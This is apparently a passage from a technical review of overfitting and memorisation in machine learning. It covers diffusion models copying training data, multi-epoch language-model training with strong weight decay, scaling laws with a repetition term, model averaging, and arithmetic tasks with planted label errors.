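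Two networks can agree without having learned the full structure of the data. Favero and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on sentences from a small artificial grammar, whose rules take about 4,096 examples to learn. With fewer examples, the model learned rules about neighbouring words, but it produced fully grammatical sentences only when it copied them from the training data. With 16,384 examples, it produced new grammatical sentences well before it began to copy. Early stopping therefore prevents copying, but a model trained on too few examples will still not have learned the whole grammar.

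### Large learning rates

*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion et al., 2025) identifies another obstacle to reaching the exact minimiser. At low noise, the empirical score changes abruptly between training points. In the example with two points and σ = 0.1, its slope is −100 near each point and 9,900 halfway between them. A network that represents such changes lies at a sharply curved minimum of the training loss. Near a minimum with curvature h, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so it moves away if h > 2/η. Gradient descent with large steps therefore cannot settle on a network whose score changes very abruptly.

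The theorem covers one-dimensional data and two-layer ReLU networks. Let Δ be the smallest gap between training points. If σ is small enough and

η > 4,096σ²/(αn²Δ),

then at every minimum where SGD can stay, the training loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at least a certain amount. This amount can be minute. With the limit on the weights that Wu and colleagues suggest, it shrinks as σ²⁰ and includes a factor of 2⁻³⁶. The theorem thus excludes the exact minimiser but not scores close enough to it to produce near-copies.

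The experiments show a larger effect. With ten training points in two dimensions, a step size of 0.05 produced samples close to the training points, while a step size of 2 produced samples that resembled a normal distribution fitted to those points. The larger step size avoids copying, but it would also lose most of the structure in more complicated data. Wu and colleagues do not claim that larger steps improve the samples.

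Large steps are unlikely to be the main reason real models produce new images. Bonnaire and colleagues point out that even where the learning rate has this effect, models still copy small training sets and stop copying larger ones. Some of the networks that Favero and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 eventually produced only copies.

### Overfitting without copying

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) tests how far these findings depend on the particular networks. It analyses kernel regression as a model of very wide networks. The number of images n grows in proportion to the dimension d, and each noise level has its own model. Training proceeds in infinitesimally small steps, so a large learning rate cannot be what prevents copying.

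Training passes through three phases:

1. For a time of order d, the model learns the covariance of the images, starting with the directions in which they vary most. The test error reaches its minimum in this phase.
2. Over times that are higher powers of d, the training loss tends to zero. The model fits the training images with narrow bumps around them. Everywhere else, its score tends to −u/σ², the score of pure noise, so it forgets the covariance it had learned.
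3. Only after a time longer than any power of d does the model reach the empirical score.

The next table gives the error in predicting the noise, averaged over the d numbers in an image, for standard normal data:

| Predictor | Test error at σ² = 0.8 | Test error at σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Population score | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pure-noise score (second phase) | 0.25 | 9.0 |
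| Empirical score (third phase) | 0.50 | 18 |

The error doubles from the second phase to the third because the empirical score replaces the unknown image with the nearest training image. In high dimensions these two images are almost perpendicular, so each adds the same amount to the squared error.

These results support the claim that fitting the training set harms the score, but they show that the harm depends on the noise level. The overfitted score is almost as good as the population score at high noise, but far worse than always predicting zero at low noise.

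They also show that a low training loss does not imply copying. In high dimensions, the second-phase score is far from the empirical score at most points, yet both have training losses close to zero. Sampling paths stay almost perpendicular to every training image, so they miss the bumps and follow only the linear part of the score. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to nearly d^(7/6), which includes the start of the second phase. This is consistent with the theorem of Farghly and colleagues because that theorem concerns the total loss over all d numbers and over noise levels up to almost pure noise, while the kernel analysis uses the loss per number and keeps the sampler's highest noise level fixed as d grows.

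An overfitted model can produce samples that are new but poor. The pure-noise score would be correct only if every clean image were the average image, so a sampler that followed it throughout would lose all the variation between images. Even with the best stopping time, this model's samples follow a normal distribution, whatever the real images look like. Real generators produce recognisable faces, so they must rely on something the analysis leaves out, such as learned features or convolutional structure.

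The predicted timing agrees only partly with the experiments. Since n and d grow together, the kernel model begins to fit the bumps after a time of order n, which matches the linear growth that Bonnaire and colleagues observed. The test loss of their U-Nets also began to rise before copies appeared. But both times grew in proportion to n, so they differed only by a constant factor, whereas copying in the kernel model takes longer than any power of d. Real networks can therefore begin to copy much sooner after they start to overfit than this theory predicts.

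## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Language models also learn a probability distribution from examples, but they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model computes a probability for every possible next token from the preceding text, called the context. Its training loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the cross-entropy loss that many image classifiers also use, measured in nats.

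A language model trained in a single pass through its text has little opportunity to overfit, because the argument for one-pass SGD applies. But new text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on training grows fourfold. One way to use the extra computation is to train for many epochs, or passes through the same text.

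### The next word as a noisy label

Suppose that "After dinner we went for a" continues with "walk" 70% of the time and with "drive" 30% of the time. Neither word is a mistake, but the context does not determine which one comes next, so the word in any particular text is a noisy label. A model that gives the true probabilities has the lowest possible expected loss, which is the Bayes risk:

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats.

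If the context occurred thousands of times in the training text, minimising the training loss would give nearly these probabilities. But most long contexts occur only once, and the training loss is then lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to the one word that followed. More epochs don't solve this, because they repeat the same word rather than add new, independent continuations.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the word it saw and 0.01 to the other. Its training loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. In a new text, the other word follows with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so

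expected loss = 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 4.61 ≈ 1.94 nats.

The next table shows what happens as the model becomes more confident:

| Probability given to the word seen in training | Training loss | Expected loss on new text | Errors of the most likely guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probability (0.7 or 0.3) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.90 | 42% |
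| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 3.87 | 42% |

The error rate is the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule, however confident the model is, but the expected loss grows without limit as confidence increases. A model that gave both words a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.69. The training loss never quite reaches zero, so more confidence always lowers it. If confidence keeps growing, overfitting is catastrophic under cross-entropy but only tempered under classification error.

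Real models also learn from similar contexts, so their losses are less extreme than in this example.

### Training loss falls while validation loss rises

Kim and colleagues trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text. They used a standard weight decay of 0.1 and measured the loss on separate validation text. With more epochs, the training loss of a 300-million-weight model kept falling, but its validation loss eventually rose.

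Larger models had the same problem. Even with the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size, the model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher validation loss than the one with 600 million. When all models trained for four epochs, the training loss fell with size while the validation loss rose. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of size, because the largest model had only 16 layers and the next largest had 24. The best validation loss without stronger regularisation was 3.75.

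In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. The validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its value after a single epoch.

Accuracy can begin to fall later than validation loss begins to rise. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Its validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests only began to fall after about 30,000 steps, or 84 epochs. We would expect this if the model first became overconfident and only later changed its answers, although the tests also measure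 different skills from predicting web text.

A flat validation loss doesn't guarantee better answers either. In the same experiments, randomly switching off a tenth of the connections in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved test accuracy. Doing the same to the units in the other main type of layer raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 51.3%, while using a weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised it to 50.0%.

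### Why stronger weight decay helps

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best values were far above the usual 0.1, and they allowed twice as many epochs:

| Weights | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs at that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
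| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

With this tuning, larger models were always better. The validation loss closely followed

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of weights in billions. By this formula, the largest model has a loss of about 3.47, and no model of this kind would get below 3.43, however large. The result agrees with the theory of ridge regression, where the best penalty removes the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold.

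Such large values of weight decay may work because they mainly remove what the model has memorised about single passages. At each step, the optimiser multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then adds a change based on the current batch. With batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, one epoch takes about 760 steps. At the largest model's peak learning rate of 0.001, anything stored in the weights therefore fades by 7% per epoch if λ = 0.1 and by 91% if λ = 3.2, unless other batches renew it. Patterns shared by many passages are renewed at almost every step, but a detail of one passage is renewed only once per epoch.

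This may also explain why, with strong weight decay, both losses fell slowly for most of the run and then quickly near the end, when the learning rate approached zero and the weights stopped shrinking. Choosing between the runs halfway through would therefore have meant picking the one that ended up worse.

### A scaling law with a term for overfitting

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The best known, the Chinchilla law of 2022, assumes that every token is new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a term for repetition. In its simplest form, their law is

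loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U,

where N is the number of weights, U the number of different tokens and R the number of epochs after the first. E represents the unpredictability of the next token. The next two terms shrink as the model and the total amount of training grow. The last term is the cost of overfitting, which rises with every extra epoch and with the number of weights per token. Repeating the text therefore has a benefit and a cost, and at some point the cost becomes larger.

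They fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, trained on 50 million to 6 billion tokens for up to 16 epochs. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P from 0.0231 to 0.0071, or by about 70%. At a weight decay of 3.0, P was only 0.0008. For 250 million weights and 100 million tokens, the fitted law predicts these losses:

| Epochs | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
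|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 3.42 |

Strong weight decay hurts performance when text is plentiful. For the same model and a single pass through 6 billion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 2.82 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.97 with 1.0. The fitted value of E also rises, from 1.84 to 2.05. The unpredictability of text cannot depend on the weight decay, so E is not a clean estimate of the Bayes risk.

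Lovelace and colleagues trained new models with the sizes and epoch counts that a more flexible version of the law predicted would be best for 250 million tokens and a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With standard weight decay, these were 3 billion weights and two epochs, and the loss was 3.14. With strong weight decay, they were 1 billion weights and six epochs, and the loss was 3.01. The improvement is smaller than the reduction in P might suggest, because the settings for standard weight decay already avoid most of the overfitting by using fewer epochs.

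### Smaller batches and changing contexts

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned the batch size as well. The models had 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights and trained on 1 billion tokens. For every size, the validation loss was lowest with about 64 sequences per batch, where similar models usually use 512 or more:

| Weights | Lowest loss, 512 sequences | Lowest loss, 64 sequences |
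|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

For the largest model, the smaller batch moved the best stopping point from epoch 8 to epoch 20. Late in training, the large batch gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, so slow training does not explain its disadvantage. Min suggests that the random variation between small batches acts as a regulariser. But with batches of 16 sequences, training took so many steps that the model overfitted again.

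In Min's experiments with batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 remained best from the first epoch until the loss stopped improving. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger values that Kim and colleagues found, also with batches of 64. Their 300-million-weight model had as many weights per token as Min's largest, yet its best weight decay was 1.6. The studies used different learning-rate schedules, and Min reshuffled the training sequences every epoch, while Kim and colleagues kept them in the same order. It is not clear which difference matters most.

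The order itself affects the loss. With batches of 64, Min's largest model had a loss of 3.011 with a fixed order and 2.977 with reshuffling. Cutting the documents into new sequences in every epoch lowered it slightly further, to 2.971. With batches of 512, the same changes lowered the loss from 3.205 to 3.124 and then to 3.064. New sequences place different text before each passage, so fewer contexts repeat exactly.

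Chen and colleagues changed the contexts more directly, by replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones in each epoch while still training the model to predict the original text. The last ten tokens before a word then stay intact only about 20% of the time, which makes it harder to recall the word from its exact context. The minimum validation loss fell from 4.015 to 3.841 and came at epoch 28 instead of 16. They lowered the minimum to 3.805 by replacing fewer tokens, reversing some sequences and sometimes training the model to predict a later token. However, their weight decay was only 0.033, so some of this improvement might disappear with stronger weight decay.

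Small batches also make training slower, because the steps have to run one after another and extra processors help less. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained this way on 10 trillion tokens, would need more than 20 years to reach its best loss. Larger batches can be the better choice when there is a deadline.

### Averaging overconfident models

Several models trained on the same text with different random starts and data orders will be overconfident about different things. Suppose that, in a new context, one model gives "walk" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "drive" 0.99. If each word is correct half the time, each model has an expected loss of 2.31. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling gives 0.5 for each word and a loss of 0.69.

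Kim and colleagues found that averaging three models in this way, each with 300 million weights, gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Averaging eight gave 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if the number of models and their size both grew without limit, but this extrapolates from averages of no more than five models for most sizes.

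The average works best when each model trains for about twice as many epochs, and with half the weight decay, as would be best for a single model. Each model then overfits more on its own, but averaging removes much of the resulting variation. The benefit does not require running all eight models afterwards. A new model with 300 million weights, trained on the original text and text that the eight models had generated, had a loss of 3.36.

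### Arithmetic with wrong answers in the training set

An arithmetic problem has only one correct answer, whereas ordinary text can have several correct continuations, so researchers can plant errors in arithmetic data and check whether a model still learns the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. In the main experiment, 5% of the training answers were wrong in every digit.

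By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in its training data and still solved nearly all new problems. The overfitting was therefore more benign than in the image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Results were similar with error rates of 2% and 10%.

The model learned the rule first. After about 4,000 steps, it gave the correct answer to almost all the corrupted training problems, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps.

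Even then, it still computed the correct answers internally. Du and colleagues read off the prediction that each layer would make if it were the last. For corrupted problems, the third layer predicted the correct first digit about half the time and the planted one about 10% of the time. The fourth layer predicted the planted digit almost every time. For the problem 3536 + 4028, whose planted answer was 6108, one unit that normally helped to produce the correct answer was almost inactive.

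They replaced the activity of the model's later layers with that of an earlier version, which had not yet memorised the errors. The model then lost most of the planted answers but still solved new problems, so memorising an error required only small exceptions to the general computation. These exceptions resemble the narrow spikes of the good interpolators, but here ordinary training produced them.

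These tests measure accuracy, not confidence, so they are comparable to the last column of the "walk" and "drive" table, not to the cross-entropy losses. They also use a rule that fits at least 90% of the training answers exactly, whereas no rule predicts the next word of ordinary text that well.

### When wrong answers become too many

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, planted many more errors in the training data and mostly used two-layer networks instead of language models. The task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible problems, and up to 80% of its answers were wrong.

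The test error showed double descent as the networks grew, and stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger networks. Smaller networks could not fit all the wrong answers in the training data, and often gave the correct answers to those problems instead. When many training answers were wrong, even large networks that fitted every wrong answer often failed on new problems.

The weights of these networks still contained the rule. A network can add numbers modulo 113 by representing each as a position on a circle, using waves that complete a whole number of cycles over 113. After Liu and Lu deleted all but the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, the network solved nearly all new problems, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. The deleted frequencies accounted for most of the memorised errors.

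This method works only if we already know the form of the rule. Selecting whole units without that knowledge helped much less, because most units contributed to both the rule and the errors.

Unlike in the four-digit additions, the networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones in the first steps of training. Liu and Lu attribute this to using the whole training set at every step, which can give a wrong answer more influence on the weights. In modular addition, networks often memorise even correct answers long before they discover the rule, so early stopping would not necessarily help.

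Large pretrained models can also fail when many labels are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports what happened when pretrained models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from partly flipped labels:

| Flipped labels | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
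| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% flipped labels than with none, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Accuracy falls sharply at 40% for all three models. These accuracies alone are not enough to tell whether the models had memorised the flipped labels or had failed to learn the task.

A rule survives 80% wrong answers in one task while accuracy collapses at 40% in another, partly because the errors are spread differently. In modular addition, the wrong answers are divided among 112 numbers, so the correct answer is still 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. With two classes and 40% flipped labels, all the errors fall on one alternative, so the correct label is only 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one.
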